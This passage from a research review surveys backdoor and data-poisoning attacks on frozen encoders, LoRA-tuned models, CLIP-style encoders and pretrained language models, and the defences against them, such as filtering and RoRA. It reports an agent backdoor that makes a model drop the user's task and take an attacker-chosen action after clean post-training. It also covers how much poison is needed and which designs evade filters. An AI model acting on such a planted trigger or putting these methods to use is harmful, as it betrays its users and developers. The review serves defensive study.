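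Scaling up a trained LoRA update left the backdoor near full strength up to a point and then weakened it sharply, as the formula suggests. Very large scales also reduced clean accuracy.

Results from LoRA variants are further evidence that rank alone doesn't decide the outcome. PiSSA starts B and A from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix instead of from zero and random values. On BERT with the rare-word trigger and SST-2, the backdoor worked 42.57% of the time after PiSSA, compared with 77.63% after full training. With the sentence trigger, it worked 99.89% of the time, so this starting point didn't protect against backdoors in general.

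The paper's own method, RoRA, randomly switches off some of the pretrained weights during training, which forces the update to learn more of the clean task. It also penalises overlap with the pretrained directions and scales up the update in the top three layers after training. On SST-2, RoRA cut the rare-word backdoor's success rate to between 2% and 8% on all three models. On CoLA with the sentence trigger, the backdoor still worked 60.06% of the time on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa.

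These are the best of several runs, and the results depend on the settings. In one LLaMA test, the backdoor worked 2.31% of the time when 10% of the pretrained weights were switched off, but 54.13% of the time when only 5% were. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell which setting was effective.

### Vision-language models with a frozen image encoder

Models that answer questions about images often keep the image encoder frozen too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a CLIP encoder produces 576 feature vectors per image, which pass through a two-layer projector to a language model. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains only the projector in its main set-up, about 21 million weights or roughly 0.3% of the model. Because the encoder is frozen, the limits on φ(Γ) still apply, although an attacker who also writes the captions has more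 freedom than one limited to clean labels.

Freezing can also help the attacker. *BadVLA* (2025) plants a backdoor in the part of a robot-control model that processes images, then freezes that part to preserve the backdoor while the rest trains on clean data.

It is hard to find a controlled experiment that trains a vision-language model twice on the same poisoned data, once with the image encoder frozen and once with it trainable. The LoRA comparisons can't substitute for one because they adapt language models with no separate frozen encoder.

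## When the frozen encoder was itself trained on poisoned data

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker poisoned the downstream data. Suppose instead that the downstream data are clean and the pretraining data D were poisoned. The poison then reaches the head only through the frozen encoder's features.

### How pretraining can put an image in the wrong place

Contrastive pretraining gives matched items similar features, so an attacker who supplies some of the matches can influence which items end up together.

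In CLIP, the matched items are photographs and their captions, each with its own encoder. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired a chosen image with captions that describe something else, such as basketball. Training can reduce the loss on these pairs by moving the image's features towards those of the captions. It could also move the captions' features towards those of the image, which wouldn't help the attacker, so they used many different captions to make moving the one image the simpler solution. For a backdoor, they put the same trigger on many different images.

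Encoders trained on images alone have no captions to falsify, but they usually learn to match two random crops of the same image. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) exploits this by combining the target with a picture from the class the attacker wants, so that one crop sometimes shows the target while the other shows that class. Suppose a crop has a 30% chance of falling entirely within the target's half of the image and a 30% chance of falling entirely within the other half. Then 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18% of crop pairs would link the target to the wrong class, and 500 poisoned images would supply about 27,000 such pairs over 300 training passes.

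The attacker's two-level problem is now:

max over ν of the average of cos(φ\*(t), φ\*(r)), where φ\* = Pretrain(D, ν)

Here t is the target, r runs over images of the chosen class, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way. The head doesn't appear because the attacker has no control over it. Liu and colleagues didn't solve this problem exactly, but their combined images raised the average similarity from 0.183 to 0.689 for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10.

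Backdoors have an extra difficulty, because a panda with a trigger on it still has the features of a panda. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, split a triggered image's features v into a part along the target class's direction u and a remainder v⊥. If the part along u has length α, then

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)

With α = 0.6, shrinking the remainder's length from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the similarity from 0.6 to about 0.95. The attack therefore links triggered images of unrelated subjects to images of the target class, which trains the encoder to ignore whatever surrounds the trigger.

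### What a clean head can repair

Suppose pretraining has given a stop sign t exactly the same features as a speed limit sign r. A head h receives nothing except features, so

φ(t) = φ(r) implies h(φ(t)) = h(φ(r))

This is true of a linear head, a ten-layer head and a nearest-neighbour classifier. More clean labels can't help, because any head that classifies one of the two signs correctly must misclassify the other.

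In the experiments, the features were close but not identical. Two feature vectors of length one with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, and a linear head's scores for the two images can differ by at most ‖w‖ times that distance. At a similarity of 0.98 the distance is 0.2, so with weights of length 10 the scores differ by at most 2. If the speed limit sign scores 3, the stop sign scores at least 1 and gets the same label. At a similarity of 0.689 the distance is about 0.79, and with the same weights the scores can differ by up to 7.9, so some heads could give the two signs different labels.

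Training on clean data is unlikely to produce one of those heads. It would need a correctly labelled example in the region where the encoder maps the target. For a backdoor, that means correctly labelled images containing the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

Extra layers in the head can separate features that are closer together. Two layers that each stretch distances up to fivefold can together stretch them up to 25-fold. But the head still has to learn where to place the boundary, and without training examples near the target, a deeper head might misclassify it or classify it correctly only by luck.

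An inaccurate head can even make the attack fail. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded every time for most target classes but only 11% of the time when the target class was "dog". The head in that experiment correctly classified only 49.5% of real dogs, so it often failed to classify a dog-like target as a dog.

Carlini and Terzis found another exception, in which a backdoor could fool a zero-shot classifier but leave a linear head on the same encoder unaffected. A zero-shot classifier needs no head and chooses the class whose caption has features most similar to the image's. Attacks on a chosen image, however, fooled the linear head exactly when they fooled the zero-shot classifier.

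They left this unexplained. One possibility is that triggered images move close to the target class's captions but not to its images. Even correct image-caption pairs match only loosely in CLIP. Yang, He and colleagues (2023) measured a typical similarity of about 0.25 in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. A linear head learns from images alone, so it might put the triggered images in another class. But this doesn't explain why attacks on a chosen image carry over so reliably.

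#### Training the encoder again

The argument about identical features no longer applies if the developer updates the encoder, because the new φ may separate the two images. Yang and colleagues poisoned a CLIP model so that captions about sheep retrieved pictures of aeroplanes, then trained it further on clean image-caption pairs. Before the further training, an aeroplane was among the first ten results for 93.6% of sheep captions. After 50 batches of 128 pairs, the figure had fallen to 3.2%, the same as in the original CLIP model. But with the highest of the three learning rates they tried, it was still 47.2% after five passes through the data.

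This was a favourable case for repair because the clean collection included correctly captioned sheep, which directly contradicted the poison. Clean data don't contradict a hidden trigger this way, and backdoors in language models often survived full training in the experiments Luong and Chen collected. Liu and colleagues also weakened their attack by training the encoder further on clean images, without losing accuracy, but collecting enough images known to be clean takes a lot of manual work.

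### How well the attacks work

| Study | Pretraining data | Poison | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, chosen image | 3 million captioned images | 3 images (0.0001%) | Zero-shot, 1,000 classes | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | The same | 300 images (0.01%) | Zero-shot, 1,000 classes | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, chosen image | CIFAR-10 | 500 images (1%) | Clean heads for objects, face masks and satellite images | 80%, 90%, 50% |
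| Liu and colleagues, chosen image | Tiny-ImageNet | 1,000 images (1%) | The same three tasks | 70%, 100%, 40% |
| Yang and colleagues, sheep to aeroplane | Flickr-PASCAL | 125 pairs (0.08%) | Aeroplane in first ten search results | 93.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, boat to dog | COCO | 1,420 pairs (0.24%) | Dog in first ten search results | 51.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, backdoor | ImageNet-100 | About 650 images (0.5%) | Clean linear head | 64.8–97.1% |

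Liu and colleagues averaged each result over ten trials, so a single trial changes the attack's success rate by 10 points. Accuracy on other images usually changed by less than a point. With the full ImageNet as pretraining data, the attack on the face-mask task still worked in seven of ten trials. A backdoor version with 1% poison worked on 96.54% of triggered images.

Yang and colleagues poisoned an existing CLIP model during fine-tuning, so their results are weaker evidence about pretraining from scratch. Freezing one of the two encoders only slightly reduced the attack's success. The attack worked for 93.6% of sheep captions with both encoders trainable, 92.0% with the text encoder frozen and 91.2% with the image encoder frozen. In the last case, the text encoder alone learned to place sheep captions near aeroplanes. The image features didn't change, so a classifier built only on the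 image encoder would have been safe even though the attack on the search engine succeeded.

Chen and colleagues froze each pretrained encoder and trained a linear head on clean data. The range in the table covers four contrastive methods, of which SimCLR was the most resistant and SimSiam the least. An attacker who controlled the training process reached 94–98% success on the same data, so poisoning alone came close to that for one method but fell well short for others. On CIFAR-10, success was between 72.6% and 85.6%. The paper gives the poisoned share here as 0.5% too, but its 2,500 poisoned images are 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

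The same encoders can look much more or less vulnerable depending on who runs the test. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Data Poisoning Based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, report success above 90% for their attack, CorruptEncoder, with 0.5% of the data poisoned and three reference images. When Chen and colleagues ran an improved version on ImageNet-100, it succeeded between 20% and 55% of the time. They also tested BLTO, an attack whose trigger worked about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the same trigger also fooled clean encoders 80–90% of the time, so most of that success came from altering the test image. A pretraining backdoor's success rate therefore means little without the same trigger's success rate on a clean encoder.

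The largest gap in this evidence is scale. One per cent of a collection the size of DINOv3's would be 17 million images, more than an attacker could plausibly supply. The share that Carlini and Terzis needed to target a chosen image would be about 1,700 images. They also tested a collection of 15 million images, where 15 poisoned images succeeded 20% of the time, but two collections are too few to show how the required number grows with collection size, up to a billion images.

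Poisoning can also make an encoder worse in general. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes an attack, related to unlearnable examples, that adds faint noise to the pretraining images. Linear heads on the resulting CIFAR-10 encoders reached only 44.9% accuracy with SimCLR, 55.1% with MoCo and 56.9% with BYOL. The encoders also performed worse when heads were trained on other, clean datasets.

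### Feasible poison for an encoder that doesn't exist yet

A pretraining attacker can't compute φ(Γ) in advance, because φ doesn't exist until training on the poison has finished. Liu and colleagues adapted *Witches' Brew* to contrastive pretraining and gave it a clean encoder to work from, but it succeeded at most 10% of the time. Their own attack needs no encoder, pretraining data or loss function. It assumes only that training will use random crops, and it worked on three different network designs.

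An attacker who poisons the encoder's training data has more freedom in one respect, because the poison can change the target's features. An individual poisoned image therefore doesn't need to have any particular features in advance.

A clean-label requirement is meaningless for image-only pretraining, where the poison only has to pass for an ordinary web image. Liu and colleagues point out that images combining two photographs are already common online. With image-caption data, the attacker must supply both the image and the caption, and a caption that plainly doesn't match its image is easier to detect.

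Each poisoned image also has to work after the random crops, colour changes and blurring that training applies to every example. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CTRL, an attack with an invisible trigger, worked against SimCLR 22.0% of the time, and 81.1% of the time when they left blurring out of training.

Finally, the attacker has to guess what people will use the encoder for. An image that resembles a speed limit sign does no harm in a system that grades X-rays. Liu and colleagues made this guess easier than it would be in practice, because they drew the attacker's 50 reference pictures from the downstream task's own test set. They could attack three tasks at once just as successfully as one, but only by adding 1% poison for each. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that the guess doesn't have to be exact. They poisoned CLIP with one collection of captioned images and tested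 it on another, and aeroplane images still appeared in the first ten results for 96.0% of sheep captions.

### Changing how pretraining works

The image-only attacks depend on random crops, so a provider can block them by cropping less. A provider can also combine the predictions of many classifiers by vote, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, with each classifier built on an encoder pretrained on a small random sample.

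| Pretraining | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: standard | 80% | 71.5% |
| 100 encoders, 500 images each | 0% | 43.1% |
| No random cropping | 10% | 39.1% |
| Chen and colleagues: standard | 82.3% | 66.1% |
| Crops cover at least 80% of the image | 0.5% | 42.9% |
| No random cropping | 0.9% | 36.1% |

No provider would accept these losses to stop an attack that might not exist. Contrastive encoders rely on random cropping to learn useful features, so weakening it degrades the encoder as much as the attack. The vote might cause a smaller loss with larger samples, but each sample would then contain more poison.

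### Filtering image-text collections

Removing the poisoned images before pretraining would leave the training procedure unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried grouping similar images and discarding the tightest clusters. This detected their basic attack but missed nearly all the poisoned images once the attacker varied them.

Captions give a filter more information. Yang and colleagues used a separate CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and caption had a similarity below 0.2. This moved the highest-ranked aeroplane image for a sheep caption from position 2 to position 49 on average, and ordinary searches worked about as well as before. But the filter relies on poisoned images having the wrong captions, and an attacker can choose poison whose captions fit.

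In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, which tends to leave shared patterns in the collection. TraceGuard uses public, frozen encoders to look for these patterns. For each image-caption pair, it checks, for instance, whether the most similar photographs have similar captions, how often the caption's phrases recur elsewhere, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit the image better. It ranks every pair by these measures, looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, and uses the agreement between rankings to decide how many to remove.

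Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. A filter based on image-caption similarity removed an average of 36.5% of the poison, and none in two attacks with plausible captions. After models were trained on the data TraceGuard kept, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases. For PoisonedEncoder, with a class name added to each image as a caption, attack success fell from 100% to zero and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The similar result for CorruptEncoder doesn't show that filtering helped, because that attack succeeded only 0.02% of the time before filtering.

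Removing most of the poisoned examples isn't always enough to stop an attack. TraceGuard detected 91.3% of the poisoned examples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.55%.

Li and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the filter. When the attacker altered both the images and the wording used in BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack, TraceGuard found only 1% of the poison. But the changes also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.40% to 8.07%. A different backdoor remained more effective. With two alternative phrasings, TraceGuard found 12.67% of the poison, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Evading the filter therefore weakened these attacks, though someone with more time might find a way that weakens them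 less.

TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested rates below 5%, which is a more serious problem for web-scale pretraining. Even with no poison present, it removed 5–10% of collections from a single source and 20% of one that mixed several sources, so it could discard unusual but legitimate material.

### What someone with only the weights can check

All of these filters require the pretraining data, which a developer who downloads an encoder usually doesn't have. Measuring accuracy on clean images helps only against indiscriminate poisoning.

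The developer could compare the encoder with one from a different provider on a short list of important inputs. If one encoder places a particular stop sign near other stop signs and the other places it near speed limit signs, the developer should investigate. None of these studies tested that comparison, and it would fail if both providers had collected the same poisoned images.

A backdoor leaves a broader trace, because the trigger makes unrelated images look alike to the encoder. In a CLIP model poisoned by Carlini and Terzis, two unrelated images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. A developer can therefore search for small patterns that have this effect. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, DECREE, a tool for detecting backdoored encoders, scored 0.96 on Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack but 0.31 on ImageNet-100. Another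 tool, SSL-Cleanse, missed the CIFAR-10 backdoor. A scan that finds nothing is thus weak evidence that a large encoder is safe.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Chen and colleagues trained a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images, using 5%, 10% or 25% of the data. This cut the backdoor's success rate to below 1%, but accuracy on clean images fell substantially. T-Core, the defence from *Secure Transfer Learning*, retrains only part of the encoder.

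## Poisoned pretraining data in language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. The developer then turns this base model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which uses a much smaller dataset that outsiders usually can't access. An attacker who can only publish text on the web therefore needs that text to enter the pretraining collection and its effect to survive post-training.

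Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, give such an attacker very little else. The attacker can add documents making up at most 0.1% of the collection, but doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data, the training settings or the format in which the finished model will receive requests. The developer's post-training data are clean. With θ for all the model's weights, the stages are:

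Pretraining: θ₀ = Pretrain(D, ν)

Post-training: θ = Post-train(θ₀, clean data)

Unlike training a head on a frozen encoder, post-training often updates every weight in θ₀, so clean data could in principle repair the damage.

### Which text reaches the training set

The feasible set Γ here is the text that survives crawling and curation. A developer's software strips menus and other clutter from each page, discards pages that look like junk and removes duplicates, so text that visitors can read may never reach the model.

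Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often public comments on web pages would get through. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many pretraining collections draw on, and detected comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. About 72% of the comments survived. The third comes from Dolma 3's filters, applied in sequence. Of the pages, 28.8% passed rules about matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed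 a check for English, and 47.1% of the remaining pages passed a quality filter.

The result, about 0.13% of documents, is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach it, so a realistic campaign would reach less. Most of the model experiments measure poison as a share of tokens, which would be much smaller than the share of documents. A 37.5-word comment is 5% of a 750-word page, so poisoning 0.13% of such pages would poison only about 0.0065% of the words.

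The estimate has other weaknesses, several of which make it too high. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, and they couldn't tell from saved pages whether a site blocks automated comments. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and those pages passed the filters as often as the rest, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. The filters also come from a single open pipeline, and companies with private crawlers and filters could let through more or less.

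Whether poisoned text enters the collection also depends on how the attacker places it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the same archive and found no text adverts, because adverts load only after a browser runs the page's code. An attacker who bought adverts would therefore reach human readers but not a model trained on the archive.

Rewording the comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't make them significantly more likely to survive filtering. One likely reason is that the filters assess whole pages, and a short comment hardly affects whether a page passes. This limits how much an attacker can gain by polishing the text, but it also means such filters don't check for poison.

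### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned pretraining data as a percentage of the dataset, which made large models look safer. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs far fewer for one simple backdoor.

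The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

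To detect gibberish, they measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Text was noticeably degraded when the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack didn't succeed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

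The gradient condition for a linear head, g(μ) + ε g(ν) = 0, suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the data. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, clean text contributes almost no gradient on what should follow the trigger. Little then counteracts the poison's gradient there, however small ε is, and the main requirement is enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the behaviour. This explanation is untested, and it can't be complete because a language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can still disturb the poisoned behaviour.

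In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them in total when many fell in the same training batch. The researchers suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

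During fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter assistant, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets give an attacker more places to insert text while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This holds for attacks that make base models produce gibberish. They didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

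### What survives clean post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence that the effects of poisoned pretraining data can outlast post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into chatbots in two stages, both using clean data. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

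The four attacks aimed to make the model produce gibberish, spread a false belief, comply with harmful requests, or reveal its prompt. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four had a measurable effect after post-training, though not necessarily a reliable one. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, whereas developers normally train larger models on more.

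A year later, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated only the first half of this result, that pretraining can plant backdoors. It planted the gibberish and prompt-revealing backdoors in models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Both worked in the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompt-revealing one worked even in the smallest. The paper tested the models before any post-training, so it doesn't show whether the backdoors survive it.

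#### A backdoor in an agent

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through the full training of an agent that operates a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models entirely on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks whose answers software can check.

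The backdoor made the agent take an action the attacker had chosen. One type of trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain anyway, and the other was text that hardly ever occurs by accident. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 requests. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Trigger and model size | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
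|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare text, 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare text, 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare text, 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

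Hu and colleagues emphasise the first column of results because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. The second column is closer to the risk in a single interaction, where the most successful attack works about half the time.

The 32 attempts at each request are far from independent. In the most successful rare-text run with the largest model, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every request had carried that risk equally, 1 − 0.9604³² ≈ 73% of requests would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. The backdoor therefore did not appear in any attempt on 80% of requests, and it appeared in about one in five attempts on the rest.

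The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects the type of request as well as the trigger. The ordinary-text triggers appeared in requests to set something up, where the planted action is a fairly natural response. The rare-text triggers appeared in unrelated tasks, where the agent had to abandon what the user had asked for. Separating the two effects would require testing both kinds of trigger on the same requests.

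The controls support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Models pretrained without poison never took the planted action, even with a trigger present, and after post-training the poisoned models took it in at most 0.06% of responses when there was no trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so a developer who checks only ordinary performance would see nothing wrong.

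Testing the base model might also miss the backdoor. Before post-training, the ordinary-text backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.3% of requests in one 4-billion-parameter run and on 85.0% in another. After post-training, the rate exceeded 87% in every run. The backdoor worked more often after supervised fine-tuning because that stage taught the model the format of the agent's requests, which the base model hadn't yet learned. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by only one or two percentage points.

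The results above come from documents that state the association between trigger and action in ordinary prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the association were much less effective. At the largest size, their success in 32 attempts was 3.2% for ordinary text and 0.0% for rare text. The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training can overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but not a learned "fact". If so, filters that look for suspicious conversations would catch the weaker attack but miss the stronger one, which uses prose.

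#### When clean training removes a backdoor

DPO did remove a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The backdoor was planted during supervised fine-tuning and made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) was enough for it to work over 90% of the time. After DPO on clean data, the models behaved much the same with and without the trigger.

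Both experiments used preference data from the same public collection, which trains models to avoid harmful answers. This training directly counters a backdoor for harmful answers but has little to do with the agent's planted action. Clean post-training may therefore remove a backdoor mainly when the post-training covers the same behaviour. But the two backdoors also entered at different stages, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

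### Are 250 documents enough for an agent?

When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the agent backdoor appeared in none of five tests, which covered all three model sizes. Souly and colleagues succeeded with the same number of documents, but theirs were much longer, at 1,680 tokens instead of about 200. Hu and colleagues also tested 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is closer to Souly and colleagues' total of 420,000. At that dose, success in 32 attempts after post-training ranged from 0.0% to 1.4% across four tests, so document length doesn't explain the whole difference. The planted action is also more complicated than gibberish, and it had to survive post-training.

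The tests with 50,000 documents, all using rare-text triggers, are harder to interpret.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains these results on its own. The results should be similar if only the number mattered, and the smallest model should have the highest rate if only the share did. The middle result also conflicts with the main experiment, where about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens gave the same size of model an average rate of 4.0%. The backdoor worked about five times as often in the smaller test, even though both the number of poisoned documents and their share were lower.

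Each low-dose result comes from a single training run, and the main experiment shows how much runs can differ. The shorter pretraining might also have made the 1.7-billion-parameter model more susceptible to the poison. To find out whether count or share matters for this behaviour, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other fixed, with several runs per combination.

### Larger models keep backdoors but lose preferences

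The agent backdoor grew stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference, such as favouring one car maker over its rival, grew weaker. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing the preference, then gave them clean instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They measured how much more each poisoned model preferred the attacker's choice than a clean model of the same size did. These are the results at 0.1% poison.

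| Model size | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The pattern is less consistent at lower doses. With 0.001% poison, the shift in preference before tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The share of that shift that survived tuning fell from about 60% to about 20%, so the remaining shifts were similar, at 1.8 and 2.3 points. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of brands, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

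#### Metric

Hu and colleagues counted the actions that models produced, while Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two ready-made answers. The second method can detect a slight preference that would rarely show in the model's output. Allowing 32 attempts inflates the agent figures but doesn't cause the upward trend, because single-attempt success also rose with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

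The "share kept" doesn't work as a common measure. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agents the format in which the backdoor could appear, so by that measure the largest agents kept about three times what they had started with. The different metrics therefore make effect sizes hard to compare, but they probably don't explain why the trends run in opposite directions.

#### Behaviour

A preference between two brands has no trigger, so ordinary training can act on it directly. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers all kinds of questions, including comparisons, and larger models may adopt the new style more completely. Post-training has much less opportunity to correct a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean examples. The backdoor that disappeared after DPO is consistent with this explanation, because the clean data covered the behaviour that the backdoor was meant to produce.

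#### Recipe

Differences between the two training recipes could also matter. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter for every model, so their larger models were trained on more text and, at a fixed poisoning percentage, more poison.

Hu and colleagues also used far more varied poison than Graf and colleagues. Their poison consisted of about 500,000 documents on many topics, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 question-and-answer pairs for each preference. At 0.1% of 52 billion tokens, and assuming about 60 tokens per pair, the largest model would have been trained on each pair more than 20,000 times. A preference learned from so few sentences might be easier to remove than one learned from varied text.

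Additional post-training stages are an unlikely explanation, because the agents went through more of them and their backdoor was already close to full strength after the first. Behaviour and recipe are both still plausible causes, and the published results can't separate them. An experiment could settle this by planting both a preference and a backdoor in the same base models, with equally varied poison, and post-training them on the same data. If the preference still weakened as the models got larger while the backdoor grew stronger, the behaviour would be the cause.

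### Open questions

#### Frontier models and complicated behaviour

The largest models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters without post-training and 7 billion with it. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but say they couldn't afford to test this. Their evidence for a trend comes from three model sizes. With the rare-text trigger, the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap, and with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate is already too close to 100% to rise much further. Many developers also train models on mostly high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

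The planted behaviours have also been simple, with the agent always taking the same action. A backdoor that writes a different hidden flaw into each program it edits would have to adapt to the program, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant behaviour that adapts in this way.

Testing this would require pretraining much larger models from start to finish, with a fixed number of poisoned documents and both a fixed and an adaptive behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk's method of running ten experiments in a single training run could reduce the cost, and they found no evidence that the experiments interfered with one another. An organisation already training a large open model could add a few harmless test backdoors in the same way.

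#### Frozen base models

In the agent experiments, supervised fine-tuning and DPO updated every weight. Many developers instead freeze a downloaded base model and train only adapters. In the results Luong and Chen collected, low-rank adaptation had almost no effect on older backdoors, which suggests that pretraining backdoors might survive it even better than they survive full fine-tuning. But the model also has to learn the agent's request format through the adapter, and if it learns the format less thoroughly, the backdoor might appear less often.

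This question would take comparatively little compute to answer because every test could use the same poisoned base model. Researchers could post-train it on identical clean data, once in full and once with adapters at each of several ranks, and compare the backdoor's success at equal performance on ordinary tasks. If ordinary performance weren't matched, a poorly trained agent could look safe merely because it fails at most tasks.

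#### Rewritten text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested how much poison survives this rewriting. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. When the poison was meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

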